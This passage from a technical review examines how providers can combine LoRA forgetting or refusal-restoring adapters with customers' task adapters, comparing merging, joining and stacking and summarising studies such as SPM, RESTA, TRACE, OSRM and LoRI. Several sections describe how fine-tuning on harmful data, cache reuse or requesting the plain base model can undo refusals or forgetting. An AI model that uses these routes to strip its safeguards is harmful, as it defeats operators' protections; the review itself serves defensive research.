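Rajput also tested what happens if the server ignores the mismatch. The base model processed all but the last token of the prompt, and the adapter handled that token and the answer. With an 8,192-token prompt already in the cache, the first token of the answer arrived in 30 milliseconds instead of 486. The task adapter kept most of its benefit. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 54.4% to 49.8%, and with a second adapter trained from a different random seed it fell by only 0.8 points, which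 could be noise. The base model alone scored 8.4%, although a length limit cut off all of its answers.

Assuming the same of a forgetting adapter would be risky. If the adapter works by changing how the model processes a person's name in the question, reusing a cache from the base model would bypass it. Rajput tested only task adapters, so the size of this risk is unknown, and the safe policy is to reuse a prompt's cache only if it was computed with the forgetting adapter active.

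Under this policy, a forgetting adapter that is always on doesn't increase the number of caches. Twenty customers with twenty task adapters need twenty separate caches with or without it. If every request can turn forgetting on or off, the number can rise to forty. The same applies to batching in llama.cpp, which puts requests with different adapter lists into separate batches.

Activated LoRA avoids the caching problem because the adapter takes effect only from a chosen marker in the text, so everything before the marker has the base model's keys and values. In pipelines that switch between adapters, Li, Greenewald and colleagues measured up to 58 times lower total latency than with ordinary adapters. If a provider merged the forgetting adapter into the base, customers with activated task adapters could all share cached keys and values for prompts that the merged model had processed. But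 they would have to train their task adapters as activated adapters, often at a higher rank. Making the forgetting adapter an activated one would be a bad idea, because the original weights would process everything before the marker.

### Choosing between merging, joining and stacking

| | Merge forgetting into the base | Join it to each task adapter | Stack at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra memory | None, unless the original base also stays in service | One copy of the forgetting adapter per task adapter | One copy in total |
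| Speed | No added work | Higher rank, which can slow other requests in the batch | An extra low-rank product in each affected layer |
| Removing the forgetting | Reload the original base | Reload every original task adapter | Set one scale to 0 |
| Who can turn it off | The operator | The operator, or a client that can request the plain base | Anyone who controls the adapter list |

The memory an adapter needs depends heavily on the base model. According to Chen and colleagues, a rank-64 adapter takes 0.21 GB on Llama 3 8B, a 16 GB model, and 6.18 GB on Qwen3 30B-A3B, a 60 GB model. The Qwen model is a mixture of experts, so its layers contain 128 alternative sub-networks, and the adapter has separate factors for each one.

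A rank-16 forgetting adapter would therefore take about 0.05 GB on the Llama model and 1.5 GB on the Qwen model. Joining it to 100 task adapters would add about 5 GB and 155 GB respectively. If some customers still need the original base, merging means keeping a second full model in memory. That uses less memory than joining once there are more than about 300 task adapters on the Llama model, or 39 on the Qwen model. These figures assume that every adapter stays in GPU memory. Servers often load adapters as needed, which reduces the memory needed for joining but makes some requests wait.

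The slowdown from joining adapters also affects other customers. Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems*, found that a rank-128 adapter took 2.7 times as long as a rank-8 adapter to read a 2,000-token prompt on Llama 7B. When they served both from the same machine, the slowest 5% of rank-8 requests waited at least 84% longer for their first token than they would have with only rank-8 adapters on the machine. The GPU code sizes its work for the highest rank in the batch, so small adapters run slower when batched with large ones. Going from rank 32 to rank 48 should have a much smaller effect, but it would still slow requests from customers who gain nothing from the joined adapter.

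Stacking also adds processing time. In Rajput's test, the rank-16 adapter increased the time to read 8,192 tokens from 413 to 489 milliseconds, or 18%. A forgetting adapter of the same rank on the same layers might add about as much again. A merged adapter adds no time, so merging is attractive for busy services. At the company Jaiswal and colleagues studied, five adapters received more than 70% of one model's requests. The researchers suggest merging such adapters into dedicated copies of the base. The provider could merge the forgetting adapter into the same copies.

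Stacking is the easiest to update because the provider only has to replace one file when it has a better forgetting adapter. With joining, it has to rebuild the adapter for every customer. Merging requires a new base model, and the provider should keep the original weights. PEFT's `merge_adapter` can be reversed, but `merge_and_unload` doesn't keep the adapter in memory.

Control over forgetting is the strongest argument for merging. A vLLM server with a joined adapter still lists the plain base model under its own name, so a client can request it and get a model with no forgetting unless the operator blocks that name separately. On MAX, adapters are off by default and the server ignores any adapter named in a request, so one missing startup option disables both the task and the forgetting. The customer would soon notice that the task had stopped working, but might never ask a question that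 revealed the missing forgetting. If the operator serves only the merged base, neither mistake can bring the forgotten content back.

Stacking is more useful for testing. With both adapters loaded in llama.cpp, an evaluator can measure their interaction in four runs, setting the two scales to 0 and 0, 1 and 0, 0 and 1, and 1 and 1. The evaluator should also send forget-set questions to every model and adapter name that customers can use, because a server that drops the forgetting adapter may return normal-looking answers without an error.

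## The view that one forgetting adapter fits every descendant

The plan that takes a provider the least work is to train one forgetting adapter on the base model and add it unchanged to every customer's descendant. The argument for this is that a descendant differs very little from its base. If fine-tuning barely changes the inputs to each layer, the adapter should have almost the same effect on a forgotten question in the descendant as it did in the base.

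Suppose the forgotten input reaches a layer with a cosine of 0.1 to one of the forgetting adapter's reading directions, and the task adapter's changes in earlier layers shift that input by 5% of its length. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, a random shift typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with any given direction, so the response changes by 0.05 × (1/64) / 0.1, or about 0.8%. If the shift points along the reading direction, the response changes by 0.05/0.1, or 50%. For the forgetting adapter to keep working, the shift therefore has to be small and unrelated to the forgotten content. A task adapter for database queries probably meets that condition when the provider has removed someone's home address, but one for medical questions may not when the provider has removed virology.

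### A rank-one adapter that erases one concept

The idea comes from image generation. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, introduced the semi-permeable membrane adapter (SPM), which removes one concept, such as the cartoon dog Snoopy, from a diffusion model. A diffusion model starts from random noise and makes a picture by repeatedly predicting the noise in the image and removing some of it, guided by the text prompt. In the linear and convolution layers of the network that makes this prediction, the SPM changes the output from Wx to

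y = Wx + (v_regᵀx) · v_sig

This is a rank-one adapter with v_reg as its only reading direction and v_sig as its only writing direction. It adds about 0.05% to the model's parameter count. Ranks of 2, 4 and 8 brought no clear improvement.

Training needs no images. Write ε₀(c) for the noise that the original model predicts for prompt c, and ε_M(c) for the prediction with the SPM running. The erasing loss is

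L_erase = E ‖ε_M(c_target) − [ε₀(c_sub) − η(ε₀(c_target) − ε₀(c_sub))]‖²

where c_sub is a substitute prompt, usually the empty one. The bracket is the prediction the SPM should produce when a user asks for Snoopy. With η at 0, it would simply be the prediction for an empty prompt. Lyu and colleagues set η to 1, which pushes the model past that point. If one entry of the prediction is 0.8 for "Snoopy" and 0.5 for the empty prompt, the new target is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2.

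The anchoring loss protects everything else:

L_anchor = E ‖ε_M(c) − ε₀(c)‖²

Here c is a random point in the text encoder's space of meanings, drawn with probability proportional to (1 − |cos(c, c_target)|)^α. With α at 1, a point with a cosine of 0.1 to "Snoopy" is nine times as likely to be drawn as one with a cosine of 0.9, so distant concepts get much more protection than close synonyms. The total loss is L_erase + λ · L_anchor, with λ set to 1,000 in most experiments.

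The anchoring loss works as a retain loss that does not require collecting a retain set. But it compares the SPM only with the original model, so it does not directly protect a style or skill that a descendant acquires later.

### Erasing one, two and three characters

Lyu and colleagues tested the SPM on Stable Diffusion v1.4, the model they had trained it on. They generated 800 images for each concept and used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, to sort each image as the target or the substitute. The first three columns below give the percentage sorted as the substitute, so for a character the SPMs target, a higher number means more erasure. The last two give the Fréchet inception distance (FID) between a concept's images before and after erasure, where a lower number means less disturbance.

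| SPMs running | Snoopy (%) | Mickey (%) | SpongeBob (%) | Pikachu (FID) | Legislator (FID) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.6 | – | – |
| Snoopy | 20.1 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| Snoopy and Mickey | 20.6 | 39.5 | 0.8 | 26.7 | 16.0 |
| All three | 25.8 | 44.5 | 41.9 | 33.2 | 20.7 |

By this measure the erasure is modest, since CLIP still classified about four in five "Snoopy" images as Snoopy. ESD, which fine-tunes the model itself, scored 77.6% on the same measure. It also did far more damage to other concepts, with an FID of 129 for Mickey (28 with the SPM) and 55 for legislators (7 with the SPM). Lyu and colleagues argue that the measure understates their result because the character is gone from the sample images and CLIP is matching other parts of the picture. Raising η to 10 increased the SPM's Snoopy score to 41.4% and disturbed the other concepts only slightly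 more.

The protective measures account for much of the gap. An SPM for Mickey trained without anchoring scored 78.9%, but the FID for Snoopy was 103.5. Anchoring lowered these figures to 35.1% and 50.3. Adding a gate that weakens the SPM on unrelated prompts lowered them further, to 13.5% and 31.3.

The figure for Mickey's SPM is 13.5% alone and 39.5% with Snoopy's SPM also running. Snoopy's SPM alone barely affected Mickey (2.9%, against 2.5% for the base). If both tests used the same Mickey adapter, the interaction is 39.5 − 2.9 − 13.5 + 2.5, or about 26 points of extra erasure. Two forgetting adapters for similar characters seem to reinforce each other, which is encouraging for a provider with several deletions to make, but there is no reason to expect a task adapter to increase erasure too.

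### The transfer test

To transfer an SPM, Lyu and colleagues replaced W in the formula with the corresponding weights of another model and left both SPM vectors unchanged. They added SPMs trained on Stable Diffusion v1.4 to v1.5 and to the popular community models Chilloutmix, Realistic Vision and Dreamshaper-8. In the published samples, the erased concepts disappear and the other images stay much the same.

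The main text and appendices give sample images but no erasure rates for these four models, so readers can't tell whether the SPM works as often on Dreamshaper-8 as on v1.4. The appendix images also show some flaws. When the concept "cat" was erased, cats either vanished from the community models' pictures or turned into people, who often kept the cat ears.

A reported failure is more informative than the successes. On v1.4, an SPM for nudity cut the number of exposed body parts by 85% on a benchmark of risky prompts. On community models, the same SPM failed to clothe the figures at a strength of 1.0 and worked only when the researchers manually raised it to 2.0. They say some of these models are optimized to produce nudity. As in the earlier two-dimensional example, the direction may still have worked, but with the strength that suited the base being too low for these models.

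Whether the method saves time also depends on transfer. Training an SPM takes 1.2 GPU-hours per concept, against 0.7 for ESD and 0.4 for Concept Ablation, but those two methods need new training for every model. For 20 concepts on five models, including some image generation, the totals are 24.5 hours for SPMs, 70.25 for ESD and 40.25 for Concept Ablation. On a single model, the SPM would be the slowest of the three. If a provider has to tune the strength for each descendant, it also loses part of the saving, although trying a few coefficients takes much less time than training.

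### Why the models must share a base

All of this assumes that the two models store the same things in the same places. Two networks trained separately can behave alike but use their internal directions differently. Adding the forgetting update −e₁e₁ᵀ from the earlier example to a model that stores the targeted content along e₂ leaves that content intact and removes whatever the model stored along e₁. In a layer with thousands of directions, a rank-one update copied from an unrelated model will most likely affect nothing important.

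Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, measured both halves of this. They fine-tuned six families of vision-language models, which match images to text, on eight classification tasks. To compare models with different weights, they recorded what fine-tuning did to each model's behavior: for every test image and every text label, how much did the similarity between them change? They then compared these tables of changes:

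- For the same task in different models, the average cosine was 0.473.
- For different tasks in the same model, it was 0.227.

Models partly share the effect of learning a task, but the weight changes that produce it can't be swapped between them. Park and Cho copied weight updates unchanged between different models with the same architecture. Accuracy barely changed, going from 56.73% to 56.71% on one task and from 56.01% to 55.99% on the other. Within a single model, adding two updates at the same strength raised accuracy from 58.7% to 78.5% on one task and from 58.0% to 79.1% on the other. An update can be loaded into any model with a matching architecture, but it works only if the models' weights have a common origin.

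A provider that switches to a new base model therefore can't reuse its forgetting adapters, but it could transfer their effect. Park and Cho's method fits a new edit to the target model so that it reproduces the recorded changes in similarity. With the sign reversed, this lowered accuracy from 61.0% to 25.8% on the task to be removed, on average across model families, and by 4.5 points on an unrelated image test. The method requires unlabeled images and class names for each task. Because it compares images with text labels, it doesn't apply directly to a text-only model.

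### Correction vectors for language models

The closest early test in language models concerns refusals. In *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) started from Llama-2-7B-Chat, which refuses most harmful requests. They trained a copy on 100 harmful questions with helpful answers, then subtracted the copy's weights from the original's to get a "safety vector" from the harmful model back to the safe one. Their method, RESTA, adds half of this vector to models that other training has made less safe. For low-rank adapters, this is the sign flip described earlier, and *SafeMERGE* (2025) re-implemented it as a negated adapter with coefficients between 0.1 and 0.5.

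Bhardwaj and colleagues made five kinds of descendant by fine-tuning on Chinese, Hindi and English instructions, on code and on mathematics. They trained each kind once with a low-rank adapter and once by updating all the weights, and computed one safety vector for each training method. The table gives the average percentage of answers to 550 questions that GPT-4 judged harmful.

| | Low-rank adapters | All weights trained |
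|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| After fine-tuning | 33.6 | 22.2 |
| With the safety vector | 13.2 | 4.7 |

The low-rank column is the closest match to a forgetting adapter running with a task adapter. The vector recovered 65% of the lost safety there, compared with 87% where fine-tuning had changed all the weights. It also didn't fit every descendant equally well. With the vector added, the Hindi model gave harmful answers to 6% of questions and the code model to 21%. The 100 training questions came from the same set of 550, which inflates these figures a little, but the vector also worked on a separate set, where it reduced harmful answers from 18.2% to 5.9% with low-rank adapters.

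The forgetting adapter lowered scores on the customers' tasks only slightly, by less than a point on average across the five low-rank descendants. The largest drop was on code, from 15.9% to 14.6%, a difference of two problems on a 164-problem test.

RESTA performed much worse in later work on newer models. Li and colleagues, who developed the TRACE patch, used RESTA as a baseline on models that malicious customers had fine-tuned on harmful data. On Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the share of safe responses from 18% to 99% after training on 100 harmful examples. The share with RESTA was only 15% after training on 500 examples from another dataset, and 8% after 1,000 from a third, slightly below the 11% without a patch. On Qwen3.5-9B, the share with RESTA never exceeded 10% in these three tests.

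No single coefficient served both the provider and its customers. In a sweep of RESTA's strength coefficient, raising it increased safety on one malicious customer's model from 10.5% to 74.4% but lowered a benign customer's score for summarizing dialogues from 50.4 to 6.3.

TRACE keeps the idea of one update per base but changes how the provider trains it. In each round, the provider first switches the patch off and fine-tunes the model a little further on harmful and ordinary examples, imitating what a customer might do. The provider then freezes the model, switches the patch on, and trains the patch to restore refusals while preserving the ordinary answers. The patch therefore has to work on a series of models, each further from the base than the last.

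The patch reached 100% safe responses in all six tests on purely harmful data, and at least 94% where customers had mixed harmful data with a real task. Task scores stayed within 1.7 points of the unpatched models' scores. When Li and colleagues replaced RESTA's safety vector with this patch but added it by RESTA's method, the best trade-off improved from 74.4% safety with a task score of 6.3 to 97.8% with 46.3. The main problem was therefore the fragility of an update trained only on the base, rather than simple addition, since the patch remained effective under the same method after training on simulated descendants.

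This is the best evidence for the view, and a provider could try the same method with a forget set in place of the harmful questions. The tests did not check for one likely side effect, refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous.

*Safety Direction Adapter* measures that side effect on models published by other people. Its rank-one adapter needs no training. In the main versions, the researchers run the base model on contrasting sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless ones, and use the difference between the average activations as the adapter's direction. On eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the average safety score was 4.9 points below that model's. The adapter raised it by about 8.5 points, with little change in unnecessary refusals or general ability. One of the eight is the instruct model's parent, the model before instruction training. It had the largest safety gap,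 at 17.5 points, and the other seven averaged about 3.

On four relatives of Qwen3-1.7B, safety had not dropped on average. The adapter still raised it above the base's level, but with a sharper trade-off against unnecessary refusals and general ability. One adapter can thus serve many descendants of one base, but the same recipe may have worse side effects on a different base.

### Whether facts transfer as well as styles and refusals

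One objection is that Snoopy and refusals are easy cases. Li and colleagues suggest that a small number of directions control refusal even after all the weights have changed, which would explain why a low-rank patch can restore it. The same may be true of a visual style. A fact such as a person's address might depend on weights that are more specific and more easily disturbed. Partial forgetting is also less useful for facts, because a model that still gives the correct address has failed completely, while a picture that looks only slightly like Snoopy may be acceptable.

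SPMs can remove quite specific content, at least from the model they were trained on. Lyu and colleagues used one to erase Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* from Stable Diffusion v1.4, which had memorized the painting. On a scale where 1 means a near-copy, the similarity between images generated before and after erasure was 0.09 for that painting, but 0.87 and 0.84 for two of his others. They published no figures on how well this kind of erasure transfers to other models.

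For factual knowledge in language models, the closest evidence comes from McKinney and colleagues, who used their method K-FADE to make Zephyr-7B, a chat model, forget hazardous biology. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell from 64.3% to 30.1%, where guessing gives 25%. Fine-tuning the model for 200 steps on Wikipedia text, harmless biology papers or part of the forget set undid the forgetting in most cases. Adding the original unlearning update a second time lowered accuracy again, even in the model fine-tuned on part of the forget set. A stored update can therefore still suppress facts after the model has changed.

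The test favors the view, though, because the fine-tuned models had already received the update once, and applying it again added to whatever remained of the first application. A customer's descendant of the original base would receive the update only once. The update also changed full weight matrices in four layers, and the fine-tuning didn't train the model for a particular task.

Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning moves a model in a direction related to forgetting, contrary to the assumption in the opening calculation. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that unlearning with negative preference optimization changed the weights in the opposite direction to ordinary fine-tuning of the same original model. If that is common, even a descendant very close to its base has moved in the direction most likely to weaken the forgetting.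 The comparison covers whole models rather than single layers, so it doesn't show how much fine-tuning would degrade a particular reading direction.

McKinney and colleagues also tested updates from two earlier unlearning methods, RMU and ELM. Before any fine-tuning, K-FADE, RMU and ELM had all brought the base model's biology score to about 30%. After fine-tuning, K-FADE's update restored considerably more of the forgetting than the other two. K-FADE had also disturbed the model's answers to ordinary instructions the least, which may be why it transferred better, though three methods are too few to tell. A provider choosing between forgetting adapters should compare them on several descendants, because their scores on the base model may not predict how well they transfer.

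## The view that the two adapters must use separate directions

A stored forgetting adapter keeps working only if the customer's training avoids the directions that the forgetting adapter needs. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this, because neither adapter is penalized during training for using directions that the other needs. On this view, developers therefore have to keep the adapters separate by restricting the directions that at least one of them may use.

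Within a layer, separate reading directions would be enough to keep the adapters from interfering with each other. If A_T x is zero for a forgotten input x, the task adapter can't restore anything in that layer, and if A_F z is zero for the customer's inputs z, the forgetting adapter can't harm the task there.

*Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (2026) supports the view, attributing interference almost entirely to overlap between the two adapters' subspaces. It also found that an adapter's directions are largely fixed after 10% of training, although the update keeps growing several-fold. If so, a customer could check for overlap early and restart, losing little training. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) gives a similar explanation for why a low-rank refusal adapter leaves other abilities intact: its subspace is nearly perpendicular to the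 ones those abilities use.

### Measuring overlap

The simplest measure compares the two updates as wholes. Write F and T for the forgetting and task updates to one matrix. Dividing their inner product ⟨F, T⟩ by the sizes of the two updates gives a cosine between −1 and 1:

cos(F, T) = ⟨F, T⟩ / (‖F‖ · ‖T‖)

For rank-one updates, the inner product splits into a writing part and a reading part. If F = σ_F u_F v_Fᵀ and T = σ_T u_T v_Tᵀ, where the u's are unit writing directions, the v's are unit reading directions and the σ's are strengths, then

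⟨F, T⟩ = σ_F σ_T (u_F · u_T)(v_F · v_T)

A positive value means the updates partly reinforce each other, and a negative value means they partly cancel. But the value can be small even when the updates overlap heavily in either their writing or their reading directions. For example, with a writing cosine of 0.5 and a reading cosine of 0.02, the cosine of the updates is only 0.01. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the inner product was zero and the task was still damaged.

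It is therefore better to measure reading and writing separately. Principal angles do this for whole subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the pair already chosen, and so on. Averaging their squared cosines gives a single number:

overlap = ‖Q_F Q_Tᵀ‖² / min(r_F, r_T)

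For reading overlap, the rows of Q_F and Q_T are perpendicular unit vectors that span the rows of A_F and A_T, respectively. For writing overlap, they span the columns of B_F and B_T instead. The overlap is 0 when the two subspaces are perpendicular and 1 when they are identical or the smaller lies inside the larger.

Two random 16-dimensional subspaces in a layer with 4,096 inputs have an expected overlap of 16/4,096, or about 0.004. Two rank-16 adapters that share exactly one direction and are otherwise perpendicular have an overlap of 1/16, or about 0.06. Even with an overlap this small, the task adapter could undo most of the forgetting if most of the forgetting depends on the shared direction. The overlap is an average over directions, so it also doesn't measure how strongly each adapter uses each one.

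The cosine between separately trained adapters is usually close to zero. In *Mostly Reading*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained one rank-8 adapter on each of 150 Wikipedia articles and found a mean cosine of 0.0066 across all 11,175 pairs. *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026) also found small cosines between two language-model adapters, though the cosines were larger in later layers.

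These low cosines don't show that the two adapters hold different things, as Pulici and colleagues point out. Suppose two adapters train on identical data but start from different random values of A. After the first training step, each update is proportional to G AᵀA, where G is the gradient for the full weight matrix. Both adapters have learned the same thing, but each is restricted to the few input directions spanned by the rows of its own A. The expected cosine between them is about r/d_in, where r is the rank and d_in is the number of inputs, or about 0.002 for a rank-8 adapter with 4,096 inputs. The cosine Pulici and colleagues measured was nearly four times this value, which suggests that training moved the A matrices toward some common directions.

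### Choosing reading directions from the other task's data

Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Unraveling LoRA Interference*, argue that comparing weights with weights misses the source of the trouble. When two task adapters run together, the second shifts the output for an input h₁ from the first task by B₂A₂h₁, which depends on that input as well as on the weights. Their method, OSRM, chooses A₂ before training so that it responds weakly to such inputs. It collects the first task's inputs to the layer as the rows of a matrix H₁ and solves

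minimize ‖A₂H₁ᵀ‖², subject to A₂A₂ᵀ = I

Without the constraint, the solution would be A₂ = 0, an adapter that does nothing. The constraint makes the rows of A₂ the r perpendicular directions in which the first task's inputs are weakest. If those inputs have average squared sizes of 9, 4, 0.1 and 0.01 along four perpendicular directions, a rank-2 adapter would start with the last two. Its total average squared response would be 0.11, compared with 13 for the worst choice. The response usually can't be exactly zero, because real inputs have some component in every direction.

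Zhang and Zhou leave B₂ unconstrained so that the adapter can still learn its own task. Ideally A₂ would stay frozen at the solution, but freezing it hurt the second task too much. OSRM therefore uses the solution only as a starting point, which encourages separation but does not enforce it. Training then moved A₂ by up to about 14% on their measure.

They tested it on eight language-understanding tasks, training one adapter per task and adding all eight with a coefficient of 0.3. The table shows average scores, and the first two columns of results are for ordinary adapters.

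| Model | Each adapter alone | All eight, ordinary | All eight, OSRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 88.1 | 70.0 | 76.6 |
| T5-large | 86.4 | 53.0 | 55.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 84.4 | 65.7 | 68.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 87.5 | 73.2 | 74.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 87.9 | 63.3 | 72.8 |

OSRM improved the combination on every model and barely affected adapters running alone. But most of the loss remained, and Llama 3 8B still lost about 15 points. The benefit also depended on the method for combining the adapters. With TIES, for instance, the 8B model scored 53.0 without OSRM and 52.7 with it.

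The benefit is doubtful for just two adapters, such as a provider's forgetting adapter and a customer's task adapter. When Zhang and Zhou varied the number of tasks on RoBERTa-large, using two other merging methods, OSRM had a clear advantage over ordinary training only above five tasks. With fewer, the two performed about the same.

OSRM also requires one party to share data. Either the provider needs samples of the customer's inputs to protect the customer's task, or the customer needs the model's internal activations on the forget set to protect the forgetting. The forget set may be the private material the provider is trying to remove. OSRM can work from averaged activations, which reveal less, but they may still reveal too much if the forgetting is meant to satisfy a privacy request.

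More data didn't always help either. With one merging method, the average score with OSRM was 83.3 using 100 samples per task but 78.6 using 5,000, which is lower than the 81.2 without OSRM. Zhang and Zhou suggest that larger samples contain more knowledge that the tasks share, so avoiding their directions discards useful knowledge. The same problem would arise in the earlier example of combining virology removal with a medical task adapter, because the directions the forgetting adapter needs to read are probably among those the customer's inputs use most.

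### Relying on random reading directions

*LoRI* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2025) needs no data to separate adapters. It fills each adapter's A with random numbers and trains only B. In a layer with thousands of inputs, independent random directions are nearly perpendicular, so the inner product of any two such updates is close to zero. The LoRI-D version trains all of B, while LoRI-S trains only the 10% of entries that were largest in a trial run.

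Their main merging experiment comes unusually close to combining a forgetting adapter with task adapters. They merged four adapters on Llama-3-8B, one that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and three for language understanding, mathematics and code. All had rank 32, and the merge was an exact weighted sum of the updates. The code score below is the share of problems solved in at least one of ten attempts.

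| | Language (%) | Mathematics (%) | Code (%) | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA, each alone | 87.1 | 64.4 | 50.8 | 91.6 |
| Ordinary LoRA, all four | 85.0 | 57.8 | 22.3 | 84.4 |
| LoRI-D, each alone | 87.3 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 92.8 |
| LoRI-D, all four | 83.2 | 55.8 | 62.2 | 86.6 |

The benefit is almost entirely in code, where merging lowered the score by 28.5 points with ordinary adapters and by only one point with LoRI-D. Refusals fell by 7.2 points with ordinary adapters and 6.2 with LoRI-D, so near-perpendicular updates did little to protect the suppressing adapter. Language and mathematics scores fell slightly more with LoRI-D. Other ways of merging ordinary adapters could also preserve the code score, but with fewer refusals. DARE kept code at 53.5%, while refusals dropped to 74.1%.

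Part of the loss may come from running the refusal adapter at reduced strength. The merge gave every adapter the same weight (0.3 in the LoRI-S version), and a refusal adapter scaled down this way would probably lead to fewer refusals even on its own. Running the refusal adapter alone at its merging weight would separate this effect from the effect of the other adapters.

Zhang, You and colleagues consider merging insufficient when safety guarantees must be strong. In those cases, they train the refusal adapter and then continue training it on each task.

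Another limitation of random reading directions is that a random A_F responds about as strongly to the customer's inputs as to forgotten inputs of the same length, because it was chosen without regard to either. LoRI therefore keeps the two updates apart but doesn't stop the forgetting adapter from responding to the customer's data. B_F must be trained to produce almost no output on that data, which works only if the retain set resembles it.

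### Thirty forgetting requests in separate directions

A stricter method prevents each new adapter from reading any direction that an earlier one has used. *Orthogonal Subspace Projection for Continual Machine Unlearning via SVD-Based LoRA* (Rahulamathavan, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) applied it to an image classifier that had to forget one class after another. The study used only forgetting adapters.

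For each request, they trained an adapter to recognize the class to be forgotten and then subtracted its update from the model. Between requests, they maintained a matrix P that removes the directions already in use. It starts as the identity. After request k, they take the main reading directions of the new update, as the columns of a matrix U_k, and compute

P_k = P_{k−1} − U_k U_kᵀ

P_k acts on the input before the next adapter receives it. For example, if the first adapter has reading direction e₁ in a two-dimensional layer, P₁ removes the first coordinate. If the second adapter's reading direction would otherwise have been (0.6, 0.8), it becomes (0, 0.8).

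The projection can happen after training or throughout it. Projecting a finished adapter is simpler but may remove something the adapter depended on. If the projection is active during training, the gradients also pass through P, so the optimizer can search for the best solution among the directions still free. Rahulamathavan and colleagues therefore prefer projection during training.

The test used ResNet-20, a small image network, on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Before any forgetting, the network's accuracy was 60.39%. Each cell below gives retain accuracy, which should be high, and then forget accuracy, which should be low. The router, a small network that sets how much each adapter contributes for each input, had the same results at both strengths.

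| Requests | Plain addition, strength 0.5 | Plain addition, strength 1.0 | Projection, strength 0.5 | Projection, strength 1.0 | Router |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56.23 / 5.60 | 48.78 / 0.00 | 59.04 / 37.60 | 58.02 / 33.80 | 59.80 / 51.20 |
| 10 | 51.89 / 13.80 | 37.58 / 1.20 | 58.68 / 50.70 | 57.19 / 48.40 | 59.62 / 57.00 |
| 20 | 45.30 / 10.35 | 25.19 / 0.25 | 59.39 / 50.75 | 58.23 / 48.00 | 60.46 / 55.00 |
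| 30 | 35.21 / 10.60 | 12.74 / 0.77 | 58.76 / 56.13 | 58.06 / 53.83 | 59.49 / 59.10 |

After 30 requests at full strength, plain addition made the model forget nearly everything it was meant to forget, but also most of what it was meant to keep. Projection preserved the retained classes, but the model still recognized 53.83% of the images it was meant to forget. If accuracy on those classes started near the overall average, 30 adapters had lowered it by only about 6 or 7 percentage points. The paper's abstract claims strong unlearning for the method, but the table doesn't support this. With the router, the model forgot even less than with projection.

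Plain addition did better than projection when there were few deletion requests. After five requests at half strength, it had 56.23% retain accuracy and 5.60% forget accuracy. Projection at the same strength had about three points more retain accuracy, but its forget accuracy was 32 points higher, meaning it forgot much less. On these numbers, a provider with only a few deletions would have little reason to choose projection.

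The number of free directions is also limited. Rahulamathavan and colleagues adapted a layer with 64 inputs, and each request's adapter had rank 4, so by counting alone 16 requests would use all 64 directions. They report that the free space shrank steadily over roughly the first 15 requests and leveled off near 23 dimensions at about the sixteenth, after which further forgetting stalled. In a separate test at strength 2.0, retain accuracy did not fall until after the twenty-fourth request.

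Running out of dimensions can't be the main reason for the weak forgetting, though, because forget accuracy was already 48.40% after ten requests, when at least 24 dimensions were free. The more likely reason is that the network recognizes different classes using many of the same features. Once an adapter for one kind of animal uses the directions for fur, an adapter for another kind can't.

A language model has far more directions available than the classifier. A layer with 4,096 inputs could hold 256 rank-16 adapters that share no directions, although many of those directions carry little information. But keeping the adapters from interfering is harder in a language model in one respect, because their effects can mix in later layers. This couldn't happen in the classifier, where the adapters modified only the final classification layer.

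### Correcting an adapter that already exists

Projection during training does not work for a task adapter that the customer has already trained. The provider could still train a new forgetting adapter to use directions separate from the task adapter's, but would need a different one for each customer. The alternative is to correct the customer's adapter after training.

*CSULoRA* (2026) does this for refusals. It estimates the directions that matter for safety from the difference between a base model and its safety-trained version. It then shrinks the parts of the finished adapter that overlap with those directions, while changing the adapter as little as possible. On adapters trained with harmful data, the method substantially reduced successful attacks and kept most of the task gains. According to the paper, the estimated directions are only a proxy and may be incomplete or mixed with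 other things the model learned.

A provider would have an advantage here, because it knows exactly which directions its forgetting adapter reads and writes. But the forgotten content may also be accessible through directions the adapter does not use, and removing overlap with the adapter would not block access through those.

If customers have not yet trained their adapters, the method in *SafeAnchor* (2026) can keep each new adapter perpendicular to directions identified as critical for safety. It updates this set of directions after each new domain, so the protected set can grow. Customers would have to agree to train this way.

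### When forgetting adapters help each other

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Model Merging Approach for Continual MLLM Unlearning* that some overlap between adapters is useful, whereas the case for separate directions assumes it is harmful. They first had models that handle both images and text memorize 1,000 invented medical reports and labor contracts. Each deletion request covered seven people. For each request, they trained a separate forgetting adapter from the same starting model, using gradient ascent on the forget set and ordinary training on the retain set.

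The strongest writing directions of the two adapters' updates had an average overlap of 0.081, and the strongest reading directions 0.012. Randomly chosen directions in a layer of this size would overlap by roughly 0.002. With six directions per adapter, the method's standard setting, a writing overlap of 0.081 is equivalent to sharing about half of one direction.

The adapters' starting values may explain the imbalance. Each A starts with different random values, which keeps the reading directions apart. Each B starts at zero, so its direction depends on the training signal, and adapters that all learn to avoid giving personal details from similar documents would receive similar signals. A customer's task adapter has a different goal, so its writing overlap with a forgetting adapter could be much lower.

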